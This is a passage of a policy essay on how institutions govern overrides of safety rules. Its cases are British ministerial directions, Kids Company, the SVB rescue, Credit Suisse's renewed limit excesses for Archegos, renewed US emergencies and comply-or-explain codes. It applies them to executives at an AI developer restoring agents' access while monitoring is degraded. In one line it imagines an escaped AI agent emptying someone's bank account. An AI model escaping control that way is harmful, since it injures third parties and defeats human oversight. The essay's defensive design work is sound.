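The high count in 2020 is also hard to interpret. Durrant (2021) notes in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* that 14 of the 19 directions concerned the pandemic, and in a crisis it can be right to spend money before anyone can show that it is good value. Durrant worries that Parliament and the press look less closely at each direction when there are so many. The Treasury's guidance, *Spending in a Crisis*, now covers how to use directions so that urgent payments can proceed. The official and the minister may then both want the direction, the official for protection and the minister for speed,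 in which case the signature no longer marks a disagreement.

### Kids Company

Kids Company was a London charity for vulnerable young people that received at least £42 million from central government. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2015) found that officials had been worried about its finances since 2002. Every few years, as a grant was running out, the charity warned ministers and the press that it would have to close services. Ministers asked officials to look at the options, and officials paid. Nobody requested a direction during that time, although Richard Heaton, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, later told MPs that he had considered requesting one for an earlier grant (Foster, *Kids Company*, 2015).

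Heaton finally asked for a ministerial direction on 26 June 2015, when Kids Company wanted another £3 million. The charity had already received its whole grant for the year, £4.3 million, in April. Civil Service World's *Kids Company collapse* reports that Heaton thought the charity had not met the conditions of the April grant, and that he had "limited confidence" in its restructuring plan. He also warned that he would report the payment to the National Audit Office, according to Civil Society's *Cabinet Office ministers overruled their top civil servant to give Kids Company* (2015).

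The two ministers responsible replied three days later in *Kids Company* (Letwin and Hancock, 2015). They acknowledged the concerns but cited the charity's "inspirational work" and judged that its promised changes in leadership gave it a realistic chance of survival. They ordered Heaton to pay, subject to conditions. The Cabinet Office's *Kids Company funding* states that the direction would take effect only once the charity had agreed to the conditions in detail, and the money went out a month later, on 30 July.

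The same day, the police announced an investigation into allegations of abuse. The trustees decided to close the charity, which filed for insolvency on 12 August. MPs later criticised the ministers for paying against official advice. The police investigation cleared the charity, however. UK Fundraising's *High Court dismisses case against Kids Company founder & trustees* (2021) reports that a High Court judge found in 2021 that the restructuring would more likely than not have succeeded without the unfounded allegations. So the collapse doesn't show that the override was a mistake, and Heaton's objection has to be justified by what he knew in June, which was that the charity had just broken its previous promises.

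The procedure didn't stop the payment. More worrying, officials who disliked the grants had kept signing for the previous 13 years. They faced the prospect of newspaper stories about abandoned children, and they depended on ministers who wanted to avoid those stories. Once Heaton did object, it took only a few days to establish in public who had decided what, and why.

### A weekend in March 2023

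American law requires a much more demanding set of signatures to rescue a failed bank's customers. The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so customers with more than $250,000 in the bank, the usual insured maximum, may lose money. Under the systemic risk exception, the government can protect them if the cheapest method would seriously damage the economy or the financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend this in writing. The Treasury Secretary then decides, in consultation with the President, and must document the decision for GAO to review.

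When Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, 10 March 2023, the FDIC announced that it would follow the default procedure. Insured depositors would have their money by Monday morning, and uninsured depositors would get a partial payment and a claim on the proceeds from the bank's assets. Most of the deposits were uninsured, and officials worried over the weekend that uninsured depositors at other banks would rush to withdraw their money. By Sunday evening, regulators had also closed Signature Bank. The FDIC and Federal Reserve boards had voted unanimously for the systemic risk exception, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had approved it for both banks. All depositors could access their money on Monday, but shareholders were not protected.

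Formally, this is about as far from a single leader's decision as an override can be, but everyone who had to agree had the same frightening information and the same deadline, the opening of the markets on Monday. Both boards also had reputations to repair after their agencies' slow supervision of the two banks. The FDIC's usual reason to resist was weaker because the law requires it to recover the cost of such a rescue through a special charge on banks.

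An outsider can't learn much from a unanimous vote under those conditions, because one would expect it both if the case for a rescue was overwhelming and if shared fear had swayed everyone. The most informative votes were probably those of the two Republicans on the FDIC's five-member board, who had little political reason to help a Democratic administration and together could have blocked the recommendation, but voted for it. The exception didn't become routine that spring. When First Republic Bank failed seven weeks later, the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase without using the exception.

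An AI company's version would be a breach just before a major release, when the safety officer, the chief executive and the board are all reading the same forecast of what a delay would cost. A fourth signature from inside the company would do little, and it would help more to find one signer whom a delay wouldn't seriously hurt.

### Many signers or one objector

Critics of double-checking say it spreads responsibility. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* lists this among the standard objections. It applies to executives too. The head of engineering takes less care over the request, expecting the safety officer to catch any mistake, while the safety officer assumes the head of engineering has already checked it. If the override goes wrong, each can blame the other for signing it.

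The second signature adds nothing if two careless approvers let through as many bad overrides as one careful person, who approves 30% of them. If the two judge independently, each would have to approve about 55% of bad overrides before that happened. If the second copies the first in 80% of cases, a rise from 30% to 35% is enough. The objection that a second signature makes approvers careless is therefore weak for independent approvers but serious for the kind that most companies are likely to appoint.

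The ministerial direction is a good reply to it, because it concentrates responsibility instead of spreading it. One named official objects, and one named minister (two, for Kids Company) takes over the decision in writing. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee said the purpose was to "locate responsibility on Ministers when they override advice". A company could copy this. If the safety officer refused to sign, the chief executive could restore the agents' access only by sending the officer a written order, with a copy to the board, and so couldn't later describe the decision as a joint one.

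This gives up the veto, which is a loss if the chief executive doesn't mind signing. It also leaves the objector exposed to retaliation, as British officials know, so only the board should be able to dismiss the safety officer or set the officer's pay. With the default, the officer at least doesn't have to start a confrontation, as Heaton did.

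## Time limits and renewals

A time limit on an override requires the head of engineering and the safety officer to review their decision, because the facts may change after they sign it. Within days, the log may be working again, or the monitor may be missing twice as many actions. Banks have detailed rules for temporary permissions, and one bank's misuse of such permissions preceded a loss of $5.5 billion.

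### How a bank permits a temporary excess

A temporary excess is a bank's permission to stay above a limit for a while. The most relevant international standard on these is *Guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024) from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors from many countries. Counterparty credit risk is the risk that the other side of a trade defaults before it has paid what it owes.

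Suppose that a bank has set a limit of $100 million on what it could lose if a certain hedge fund defaulted. The bank compares its exposure with the limit at least once a day, and one morning the figure is $112 million. (It may also have set an early warning at, say, $90 million.)

Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, the traders' managers then have to tell the chief risk officer and senior management promptly. If the breach could endanger the bank's finances, the chief risk officer takes it to the chief executive and the board. The chief executive also sets a policy for when to notify the bank's supervisor, and internal auditors check whether people report breaches.

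Next, the bank works out the cause. In an active breach, the fund has made new trades. In a passive breach, market prices have moved without any new trades. A technical breach comes from bad data. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wants passive breaches to get the same review and challenge as active ones, which is sensible because the bank would lose the same money either way. A technical breach still needs an approved exception, which should be small enough for the limit to keep working while someone fixes the data. If the limit is $100 million and an error has added $12 million to the figure, the bank can allow $112 million for now, so that a real increase would still show up.

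The traders ask for the exception, but a risk function independent of them has to approve it. Larger exceptions also need senior management's approval, and the bank keeps a record. Suppose the risk manager allows up to $115 million for ten business days, provided the fund hands over $15 million in collateral by the fifth day. The collateral is the plan for returning below the limit, since it would reduce the exposure to $97 million. If prices keep rising and the exposure reaches $116 million on day three, the permission no longer covers it and the traders have to ask again.

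A risk committee of senior managers reviews the exceptions that others have approved and reports regularly to the board's risk committee. The managers' committee can delegate approvals but remains accountable for them.

Expiry dates are the least developed part of the guidance on exceptions. The Basel guidelines' chapter on exceptions sets no maximum length and doesn't mention renewals, and the Financial Stability Board only asks managers to act "in a timely manner". Each bank therefore has to decide how long a temporary exception can last.

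### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was the private investment firm of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. When it defaulted in March 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, roughly 340 times what it had earned from Archegos in 2020. The bank's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate and published the findings as the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined two of the bank's subsidiaries £87 million, and its *Final Notice* (2023) gives more detail on the permissions.

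Archegos mostly bet on shares through swaps, contracts in which the bank paid Archegos when a share rose and Archegos paid the bank when it fell. At the start, Archegos gave the bank a fixed sum, called margin, to protect it against a default. If the margin was 7.5% of a position and the share price then doubled, it covered only 3.75%, so the bank's risk grew whenever Archegos did well. Between 1 January and 16 February 2021, one measure of that risk rose from $30 million to $529 million, although Archegos's swap positions barely changed.

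Archegos exceeded three of the bank's limits.

| What the limit covered | Limit | Exposure | How long the breach lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential exposure, the most the bank was likely to lose in a default (95% confidence) | $20 million | $528 million in August 2020 | Flagged for 169 days, until early March 2021 |
| Loss beyond the margin in a simulated stock market crash | $250 million | $828 million in July 2020 | Nearly every week from mid-July 2020 until the default |
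| Loss in a wider simulated crisis, at one UK subsidiary | $400 million | $799 million in September 2020 | Covered by a temporary excess from October, then by a renewal |

The Prudential Regulation Authority puts the first breach at more than 170 business days, or about eight months.

The credit risk department received reminders almost weekly. In September 2020 its analyst for Archegos complained to a supervisor that the unit meant to control the traders' risk was run by "a salesperson learning the role". Later that month Archegos came before a new committee whose members included the investment bank's chief risk officer, its chief operating officer and the head of equities. The committee set no deadline and decided to "revisit the counterparty at a future meeting", which it did more than five months later. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled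 first hearing of Archegos on 24 March 2021, two days before the default. The chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, told reporters that "Archegos was discussed, but it was not escalated", according to Fortune (2021).

The temporary excess concerned the third limit. The UK subsidiary had 30 business days to cure a breach of that limit before the matter went to its risk committee, and that period ended on 6 October. On 2 October the credit department asked for a special limit of $900 million for Archegos. The bank's rules allowed this if there was either a plan to reduce the exposure or a compelling business reason with measures to contain the risk. The department said it was reducing the risk gradually and would soon move Archegos to another UK subsidiary, where the limit was $800 million. It also warned that a sudden demand for margin might damage the client relationship.

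A senior risk officer approved the request that evening, with no explicit conditions and an expiry date of 30 November. The British credit staff had noted that the portfolio already exceeded $900 million and would take several days to sell, but there is no sign that anyone told the officer this. The new limit was only $100 million lower than the subsidiary's limit for clearing houses and major governments.

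On paper, this had most of the features of a proper temporary excess, including a written request, approval from outside the trading business, a maximum amount and an end date. But moving a client to a subsidiary with a higher limit doesn't reduce how much the bank could lose on the client.

At the end of November, the credit department asked for another month on the grounds that the exposure had not materially changed, which meant the plan had failed. The request reached the risk officer on the evening of 2 December. The officer approved it by the next morning, after speaking to the head of equities, whose business made money from Archegos. By the regulator's dates, the first permission had expired two days earlier, apparently without consequence.

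Archegos moved to the other subsidiary in December and immediately breached the limit there too. In early 2021 the bank also raised its other two limits for Archegos, just after downgrading the firm's credit rating. JPMorgan had raised a breached limit in 2012, shortly before its own large trading losses.

The committee set its last deadline on 8 March 2021. It decided to move Archegos within a couple of weeks to margin that would grow with its positions, and to ask for an extra $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week. The $250 million was less than a fifth of the extra margin that the bank's own proposal would have required on the first day. Archegos had been ignoring that proposal, and it cancelled three calls about it in the five business days before it defaulted. Meanwhile, the bank returned $2.4 billion of surplus margin at Archegos's request. The contract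 required this, but it also allowed the bank to demand more margin at three days' notice. The bank never used that right without Archegos's agreement.

The staff had one reasonable excuse. A new model for potential exposure had produced some false readings in 2020, so people tended to discount its results. The bank did not confirm that the figures were correct until February 2021, some ten months after Archegos began breaching the limit regularly. A month later, three weeks before the bank lost billions, the same model put the potential exposure at about $220,000. The staff were right to distrust the model, but it was understating the exposure when they had suspected it of overstating it. Their excuse did not apply to the crash simulation, a separate measure that had shown a large breach since the previous summer.

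Other clients besides Archegos were also over their limits. In October 2020 the bank's auditors found 180 active breaches that had been open for an average of 47 days, and 824 passive ones that had been open for an average of 100. They attributed the delays partly to the lack of set timelines. The bank could work quickly when it had to, moving 195 clients to the new kind of margin in the 90 days after the default, compared with four in the months before it.

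If the permission had really ended on 30 November, the bank would still have had almost four months before Archegos defaulted. Archegos's positions with the bank were worth about $8 billion in late November and more than $20 billion by March. A ban on new trades would have slowed that growth but not stopped it, because much of it came from rising prices. The default consequence for a passive breach therefore has to include a step that reduces the exposure itself, in this case a demand for more margin.

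### How renewal defeats expiry

A 14-day permission at a bank or a developer can last most of a year if people keep renewing it. If they renew it with probability *p* each time it runs out, it lasts for at least one period, reaches a second with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of periods is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*), so the expected life is 14/(1 − *p*) days.

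| Chance of renewal each time | Expected life of a 14-day permission |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 days |
| 0.5 | 28 days |
| 0.8 | 70 days |
| 0.95 | 280 days |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 adds six weeks, and going from 0.8 to 0.95 adds seven months. At 0.95, about one permission in four is still running after a year. Credit Suisse wasn't granting 14-day permissions for its 824 passive breaches, but if it had been, an average life of 100 days would imply that it renewed about 86% of them. (This treats the average age of the open breaches as their average life, which is rough.)

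Shorter permissions help only if reviewers take each renewal seriously. A seven-day permission that reviewers renew 95% of the time lasts 140 days on average. But weekly forms are a nuisance, and reviewers may start to approve 97.5% of them, which would double the average to 280 days.

The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same, but in practice it probably rises. Each renewal gives people more time to build their plans around the exception, and whoever approved the last request would have to explain what had changed if they refused the next. Suppose the chance of renewal is 50% the first time, 70% the second and 90% from then on. Half of all permissions then end on schedule, but the 35% that are renewed twice will last another 140 days on average. A company checking whether its time limits work should therefore look at its oldest permissions before the typical one.

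### An emergency from 1979

Declaring a national emergency gives an American president legal powers that presidents don't normally have. Before 1976, a declaration had no end date. According to GlyphSignal's *National Emergencies Act*, a Senate investigation in 1973 found four old emergencies still in force, including one from the 1933 banking crisis and one about a postal strike. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice that it will continue. Presidents have been renewing emergencies under this law for almost half a century.

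In November 1979 Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran and blocked Iranian government property. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since then has continued the emergency, as Little (2025) recounts. The Brennan Center's June 2026 list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, gives November 2025 as the latest renewal, which makes 46 in a row. Even if each renewal had a 95% chance, a run that long would happen only about one time in eleven.

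The number of national emergencies in effect has also grown. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reports a Congressional Research Service count of 30 emergencies in effect and 21 that had ended as of 1 February 2019. Little puts the number in effect at around 40 in January 2025.

Emergencies do end, but presidents declare new ones faster than old ones end. An emergency that lasts a long time doesn't prove that a president is abusing the law. Many of these emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions, and a president may have good reasons to keep sanctions on Iran for decades. But the sanctions are then permanent policy, and the president has to declare every year that they are a response to an emergency.

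Renewing is also very easy. Counsel Stack reproduces the September 2024 notice that continued the emergency over the attacks of 11 September 2001. The reason it gives is "Because the terrorist threat continues", which a president could truthfully write in any year. The president who signs the renewal is also the person whose powers would lapse without it. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) argues that the president won't exercise restraint and that Congress and the courts must impose it.

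Extensions are much rarer at American nuclear plants, with only one among the 52 entries on the NRC's list of enforcement notices. An operator usually needs only enough time to finish a particular repair and must get an outside regulator to agree, while a president can add another year without anyone else's approval.

### Four ways to stop a permission from renewing itself

Suppose a 14-day permission continues past its end date 95% of the time. In 60% of cases someone decides to renew it, and in the other 35% it continues because nobody does anything. The table compares four remedies, using invented figures for how much each one changes people's behaviour.

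| Remedy | Assumed effect | Expected life |
|---|---|---|
| None | It carries on 95% of the time | 280 days |
| A fresh case each time | It carries on 80% of the time | 70 days |
| A higher approver each time | 95% at the first renewal, 80% at the second, 50% after that | 49 days |
| No more than two renewals | It carries on 95% of the time until the cap | 40 days |
| Automatic return of the default | Only the 60% that someone decides to renew carry on | 35 days |

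The ranking depends on the assumptions, but the remedies also work against different problems.

Automatic return guards against neglect by making the suspension take effect, preferably through software, if nobody has approved a renewal when the permission runs out. It would close gaps such as Credit Suisse's two days without a permission in December 2020. It does not stop people from renewing on purpose. US national emergencies already lapse automatically unless renewed, and presidents sign the renewal notice in time. If 95% of the renewals were deliberate, the expected life of a permission would still be 280 days.

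Requiring a fresh case is aimed at those deliberate renewals. The person asking has to justify the excess as if the breach had just happened, and explain why the last plan didn't work. A simple test is whether the request contains anything that couldn't have been written last time. The credit department's November request would have failed this test because its point was that nothing had changed, and "the terrorist threat continues" would have failed too. This remedy depends heavily on who reads the request, because it's easy to find something new to say every two weeks.

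Sending each renewal to a more senior person makes asking more uncomfortable and brings in someone who hasn't already said yes. Banks usually choose the approver by the size of the breach. At Credit Suisse, breaches of the crash limit above $125 million went to the investment bank's chief risk officer, and those above $1 billion went to the global chief credit officer. An $800 million breach could stay with the chief risk officer however old it was. After the audit, the bank agreed to specify which committees should review any breach more than 40 days old. But senior people know less about the details and may assume that their juniors have checked them. If they approve 95% of what reaches them, the expected life goes back to 280 days. They may also want the work to continue even more than their juniors do.

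A cap on renewals is the only one of the four that still works when everyone involved wants to carry on. It is also the most likely to cause harm, because some needs outlast it. The law on failing banks allows 90-day permissions for about a year, with a very demanding exception after that. A cap also gives people a reason to evade it, by letting the permission lapse and opening a new one under another name, or by moving the client to a subsidiary with a different limit, as Credit Suisse did. The count should therefore continue when the same risk moves to a new permission or entity. It also shouldn't restart after a brief dip. Credit Suisse's count stopped at 169 days in early March 2021 because Archegos's potential exposure fell below the limit, but a week later that exposure was $227 million. A count of days above the limit over the previous six months would still have shown the breach.

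An AI developer could combine the four measures with fairly little effort. Suppose 3.5% of its agents' actions are going unmonitored, above the company's 2% limit, because part of the monitoring system has failed and will take days to repair. The head of engineering and the safety officer allow up to 4% until 6 p.m. on Friday, when the software withdraws the agents' access unless a new permission is on file. A request for renewal must arrive by noon, to leave time to read it, and must explain why the repair isn't finished. A second renewal goes to the board, and a third isn't allowed. If the company needs to run at 3.5% for months, it should say so openly and debate whether 2% is the right limit.

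The expiry date also matters. In the invented model, an upcoming launch that doubled the leaders' bias raised the override rate from 50% to 70%. If renewals follow the same pattern, a permission that expires the day before a release will usually get another two weeks, while one that expires the Monday after is more likely to end on time.

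## Disclosure and the comply-or-explain model

American presidents publish a notice each time they renew a national emergency, yet they keep renewing them, so publication alone evidently doesn't deter much. Disclosure can deter leaders from an unjustified override only if someone outside the decision reads the reason, recognises that it is weak, and penalises the leaders for it.

In the invented model, where the leaders' bias is 0.4, suppose there is a 50% chance that an outsider reads the reason for an override. A reader recognises a bad reason 80% of the time, and the leaders then suffer a penalty of 1. The expected penalty for a bad override is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.4, which is just enough to deter all bad overrides. If readers wrongly condemn 10% of good overrides, the expected penalty for a good one is only 0.05. A form or a fee imposes the same burden on good and bad overrides, so disclosure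 is potentially a much better deterrent.

But the chances multiply, so a low chance at any one step is enough to weaken the deterrent. If only 10% of reasons are read, the expected penalty for a bad override is 0.08, and leaders make harmful overrides after 16% of breaches, compared with 20% when there is no penalty.

### From Cadbury to the current Code

British listed companies have been subject to a rule of this kind for more than thirty years. In 1992 a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury published a two-page code of good practice for company boards, with 19 provisions. Companies didn't have to follow it, but the London Stock Exchange's listing rules required them to state whether they did and give reasons where they didn't. This became known as "comply or explain", a phrase the committee never used, as Cheffins and Reddy note in *Thirty Years and Done* (2022). Nearly 100 countries have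 since adopted codes of their own.

A 1998 version of the code, the Combined Code, added broad principles to the detailed provisions. It became the UK Corporate Governance Code in 2010. By 2014 it had 55 provisions, which a 2018 rewrite cut to 41. The current version, from 2024, applies to financial years starting from January 2025, except for a stricter provision on internal controls that took effect a year later. Under typical provisions, one person shouldn't be both chair and chief executive, at least half the board should be independent, and a chair should leave after nine years.

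The standard for explanations also rose. According to the governance magazine Board Agenda, the Cadbury report called for "reasons", a 1995 report on executive pay told companies to "explain and justify", and the 1998 report called for explanations that reflected a company's "special circumstances".

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) writes the Code, and the Financial Conduct Authority, a government regulator, makes the listing rules that require companies to report on it. Companies must describe how they apply the principles. They must also disclose each provision they don't follow and give reasons. The law firm HSF Kramer's *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting* traces this second duty to rule 6.6.6(6) of the current listing rules. No regulation covers what the reasons should contain, as the accounting scholar Philip Shrives and co-authors point out, so shareholders have to judge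 them.

Under comply or explain, a company can depart from the Code without anyone's permission. A board that wants its chief executive to be chair as well, for example, only has to explain why. Even if the explanation is weak, the departure stands unless enough shareholders object strongly enough to change the board's mind. By contrast, a bank regulator that wants to delay closing a failing bank needs the FDIC's agreement, and if its argument is too weak to persuade the FDIC, the closure goes ahead. Comply or explain is therefore weaker than a default that only a second party's consent can lift, even when the explanations are good.

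### What companies wrote

In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005, published in final form as a journal article in 2010), Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud checked 1,286 annual reports from 245 large non-financial companies, covering 1998 to 2004, against eight provisions. This gave 10,288 chances to comply or explain, and companies complied in 8,712 of them, or about 85%. Many of the explanations given for not complying were poor.

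Companies gave no explanation in 17% of the remaining 1,576 cases, which broke the regime's one firm rule. That share hardly changed over six years. Arcot and colleagues sorted the rest by whether the company mentioned anything specific and checkable about its own situation. For most provisions, about six departures in ten came with a general statement and two in ten with a specific one.

The drug company GlaxoSmithKline gave a specific reason for keeping executives on contracts with two years' notice: it needed to protect its intellectual property. The news agency Reuters hadn't named a senior independent director because it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present". Unlike GlaxoSmithKline's reason, this gave readers nothing specific to dispute. Arcot and colleagues applied a generous test, since they didn't assess whether a specific reason made business sense.

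Companies didn't improve their explanations when questioned, either. Most repeated the same explanation each year until they switched to full compliance. Only one company in the sample stopped following a provision and gave a specific reason other than a temporary vacancy or something similar. If companies had used the Code to adjust their governance as circumstances changed, many more should have done this.

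Companies outside Britain did little better. A 2009 study for the European Commission examined 270 listed companies in 18 member states, according to *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*, a summary by GUBERNA, the Belgian institute of directors. The study found that most explanations were unsatisfactory and that in many countries hardly anyone was monitoring them. Regulators and institutional shareholders still widely supported comply-or-explain, according to *Europe* (2009), a post on the blog Corporate Law and Governance.

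### Investors who forgive a rising share price

Shareholders seem to have paid more attention to share prices than to bad explanations, which they are supposed to punish. A price is easier to check than whether an unusual board structure is a good idea. In *Comply or Explain*, MacNeil and Li (2006) looked at companies in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, that had departed from the Code year after year. They found, at least on first inspection, a link between a company's share performance and how much non-compliance its investors tolerated.

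The supermarket chain Morrison, for example, departed from six of the eight provisions that Arcot and colleagues studied. In 2004 it had no non-executive directors, no audit committee and no formal committee on pay. Morrison stated in its report that the directors were "mindful" of the Code and reviewed the situation regularly. Shareholders apparently accepted this while profits were good. In July 2004, after taking over a rival, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more followed. Within a year, its shares had underperformed the market by almost 40%. Investors pressed for change only after these losses, and the company appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

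Investors may have been losing money by ignoring explanations. Shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned over 12% a year more than shares in companies that gave general reasons or none, after adjustment for company size and valuation. A gap that large is somewhat suspect, especially since the calculation didn't adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, and the period included the end of the technology boom. But if even part of the gap is real, a poor explanation was a useful public warning about the company.

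Deterrence that depends on the share price is weakest when leaders are most confident. In the invented model, suppose good returns halve the penalty for a bad override from 1 to 0.5, making the expected penalty 0.2. Leaders then make harmful overrides after 10% of breaches instead of none. If good returns also double the leaders' bias to 0.8, the figure is 30%. An AI developer with a popular product and a rising valuation would be in that position.

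Investors also react more strongly to harm done to some victims than to others. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured how share prices reacted when British financial regulators announced penalties. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, which suggests that publicity can hurt a company badly. But these losses followed misconduct that harmed customers or investors, not misconduct that harmed third parties. If an escaped AI agent empties someone's bank account, the victim may be neither a customer nor an investor of the developer. Shareholders would then have little reason to punish the override that let it happen, unless a court or regulator made the company pay.

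### Complying to avoid explaining

The regime's defenders point to how many companies followed the Code though no law required it. In Arcot and colleagues' sample, average compliance with a provision rose from 77% in 1998 to 91% in 2004, and the share of companies that limited executives' contracts to a year's notice rose from 35% to 80%. By 2014, 94% of companies followed every provision or all but one or two, according to a speech by Sir Win Bischoff, then the FRC's chairman, that Hinks reported in *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’* (2015).

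Bischoff argued that flexibility had allowed the Code to set higher standards than a law could. This is plausible, because a law has to suit every company it covers and so tends to set low requirements. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) gives the example of audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts. Fully independent committees were normal in Britain well before European law required listed companies to have a committee with even one independent member. There is no comparison group, and scandals such as the collapse of Enron in 2001 also made companies more careful, but the large change in practice coincided with a rule that companies did not have to follow.

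A less flattering explanation for the high numbers is that companies comply because explaining is unpleasant. Cheffins and Reddy accept that early versions of the Code probably made managers more accountable, but argue that investors now treat it as a checklist and push companies into arrangements that don't suit them. They want to abolish the Code and keep some disclosure rules. The Institute of Directors has published a similar complaint from a former supporter of comply or explain who once worked at the fund manager Standard Life Investments. *From principles to prosperity* argues that large index funds now own shares in thousands of companies and can't study each one's reasons. It adds that departing from any of the 41 provisions risks a row, so companies have little reason to do it.

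The regulator, the FRC (2026), partly agreed in March, acknowledging that suspicion of departures leads companies to declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better. Its guidance published the same day, *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026), reports that several companies had claimed full compliance when they had departed from the Code and not disclosed it.

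Some reluctance to explain an override is useful in a safety rule. If the head of engineering leaves the agents suspended because writing to the board would be embarrassing, the rule has worked, provided the danger was real. But an executive who dreads a public explanation can also avoid it by concealing the breach. Making overrides more embarrassing therefore increases the need for someone else to report the reading that triggers the rule.

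An override rate is hard to interpret from outside, as the numbers of disclosed departures show. Each year the FRC reviews a sample of annual reports. Its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) shows that 73 companies disclosed at least one departure in the 2022 review, followed by 63, 28 and 25 in the next three. Some of that fall was real compliance. Many companies used to explain why their executives had better pensions than other staff, and by 2025 only three of the 100 companies reviewed still did. Some of the fall was probably due to caution, and an unknown part may have been due to companies not disclosing their departures.

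The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reports that the number of companies departing from the Code rose again this November, to 39 out of 100, in the first review under the 2024 Code. Chance alone would produce a rise that large only about one year in thirty. The FRC welcomes the rise as a sign that companies are actively using their flexibility. That may be right, but the Code had also changed, and the FRC paid special attention this year to smaller companies, which depart from it slightly more often. The FRC still found the quality of explanations inconsistent.

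The FRC sensibly advises that an explanation should set out the background, give a convincing reason, describe the risks and what the company is doing about them, state whether and when the company will comply, and be easy to understand. Its own sample of a stronger explanation is less reassuring. In the sample, a board should have had an outside review of its performance in 2021, but decided each year that too many directors were new for a review to be worthwhile, and planned to reconsider in 2025. This is more informative than the weak sample, which only mentions an anonymous questionnaire. But the board had renewed a temporary exception every year without setting an end date or needing approval from anyone outside the company.

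Companies can also use clear writing to disguise self-interest. Grzegorz Trojanowski, a finance researcher at the University of Exeter, found with co-authors that companies sometimes use the Code's flexibility opportunistically. They also found that companies whose boards followed the Code more closely performed better, but investors didn't value this accordingly.

### A public order with one author

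An explanation in an annual report comes from "the board", concerns an arrangement that may have existed for years, and appears among a hundred or more other pages. Canada and New Zealand have designed an override that is much harder to overlook. Their governments can order the central bank to change monetary policy, but must do so publicly.

Canada's rule came out of a dispute in 1961, when ministers wanted easier monetary policy than James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, would give them. They had no legal way to instruct him, so they introduced a bill to declare his post vacant. The Senate rejected the bill, but Coyne resigned. The next governor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could overrule the Bank in a serious disagreement but would have to do so publicly. Parliament put this into law in 1967.

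Section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act requires the finance minister to consult the governor. If they still disagree, the minister may, with the cabinet's approval, issue a written directive that the Bank must obey. The directive must be in specific terms and apply for a specified period. The government must publish it immediately in the official gazette and lay it before Parliament within 15 days, or soon after Parliament next sits.

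New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 made price stability the aim of monetary policy. Section 12 let the government substitute a different economic objective for up to 12 months at a time by issuing a formal order, which had to be public. A 2021 Act replaced that law but kept its monetary policy provisions largely unchanged.

Both powers have nearly all the features of a documented override. The weakest feature is the second signature, because it comes from the minister's own cabinet colleagues or the governor-general acting on their advice, and the central bank can't refuse. Disclosure therefore has to be the main restraint on the minister. It works well here, since everyone knows which minister gave the order and on what day. Currency and bond traders read the order within minutes and can push up the government's borrowing costs by the afternoon. A governor who received a directive might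 well resign, which would make the news worse.

No government in either country has used its power. That is about 59 years in Canada and 36 in New Zealand.

One reading is that ministers were deterred. They have surely disagreed with their central banks in that time, but issuing a directive would have done them more harm than good. In Lohmann's theory, a government that would be hurt by using an override does so only in an extreme crisis. The other reading is that the power is irrelevant because ministers who want a different policy have easier ways to get it. New Zealand's government and central bank agreed on a looser inflation target in 1996 and again in 2002. In Canada, many politicians had attacked Governor John Crow's high interest rates, and a new government replaced Crow when the governor's term ended in 1994. Neither government needed a directive. Central bankers may also make small,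 unrecorded concessions in private meetings.

The record can't settle the question. Even if each government had a 2% chance of using its power in any given year, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of seeing no directive in 95 years. A list of serious disputes and how each one ended would help. In the public cases, the threat of publicity seems to have kept ministers from giving orders, but it did not keep them from changing the target or replacing the governor.

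Naming the person responsible isn't enough by itself to deter overrides. British ministerial directions carry a minister's name, yet ministers gave 19 of them in 2020. Deterrence probably also depends on who reads the disclosure and how quickly they respond. A committee of MPs may criticise a minister months after a direction, while traders can make a finance minister regret a directive the same day.

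### Who should read it

The readers of an AI developer's overrides would differ in what they understand and what they can do.

| Audience | Ability to judge the reason | What they can do about a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | High among those who run the systems | Object, leak or resign, at some risk to themselves |
| Board | Limited, because most of its information comes from management | Cut the chief executive's pay or dismiss them |
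| Regulator | Good if it has technical staff and can see the records | Investigate, and fine or restrict the company where the law allows |
| Public | Low, apart from a few specialists | Take their business elsewhere, sell shares, or press politicians to act |

Staff are an easily overlooked check on the reasons executives give for an override. If the head of engineering writes that 3,500 log records arrived late on Tuesday, the engineer who looks after the logs knows whether that is true. An executive who expects this engineer to read the override form is less likely to make something up. But the engineer can't punish anyone, and the board, which can, wouldn't notice the lie. Disclosure to staff is therefore useful mainly if they have a safe way to tell the board or a regulator that a stated reason is false.

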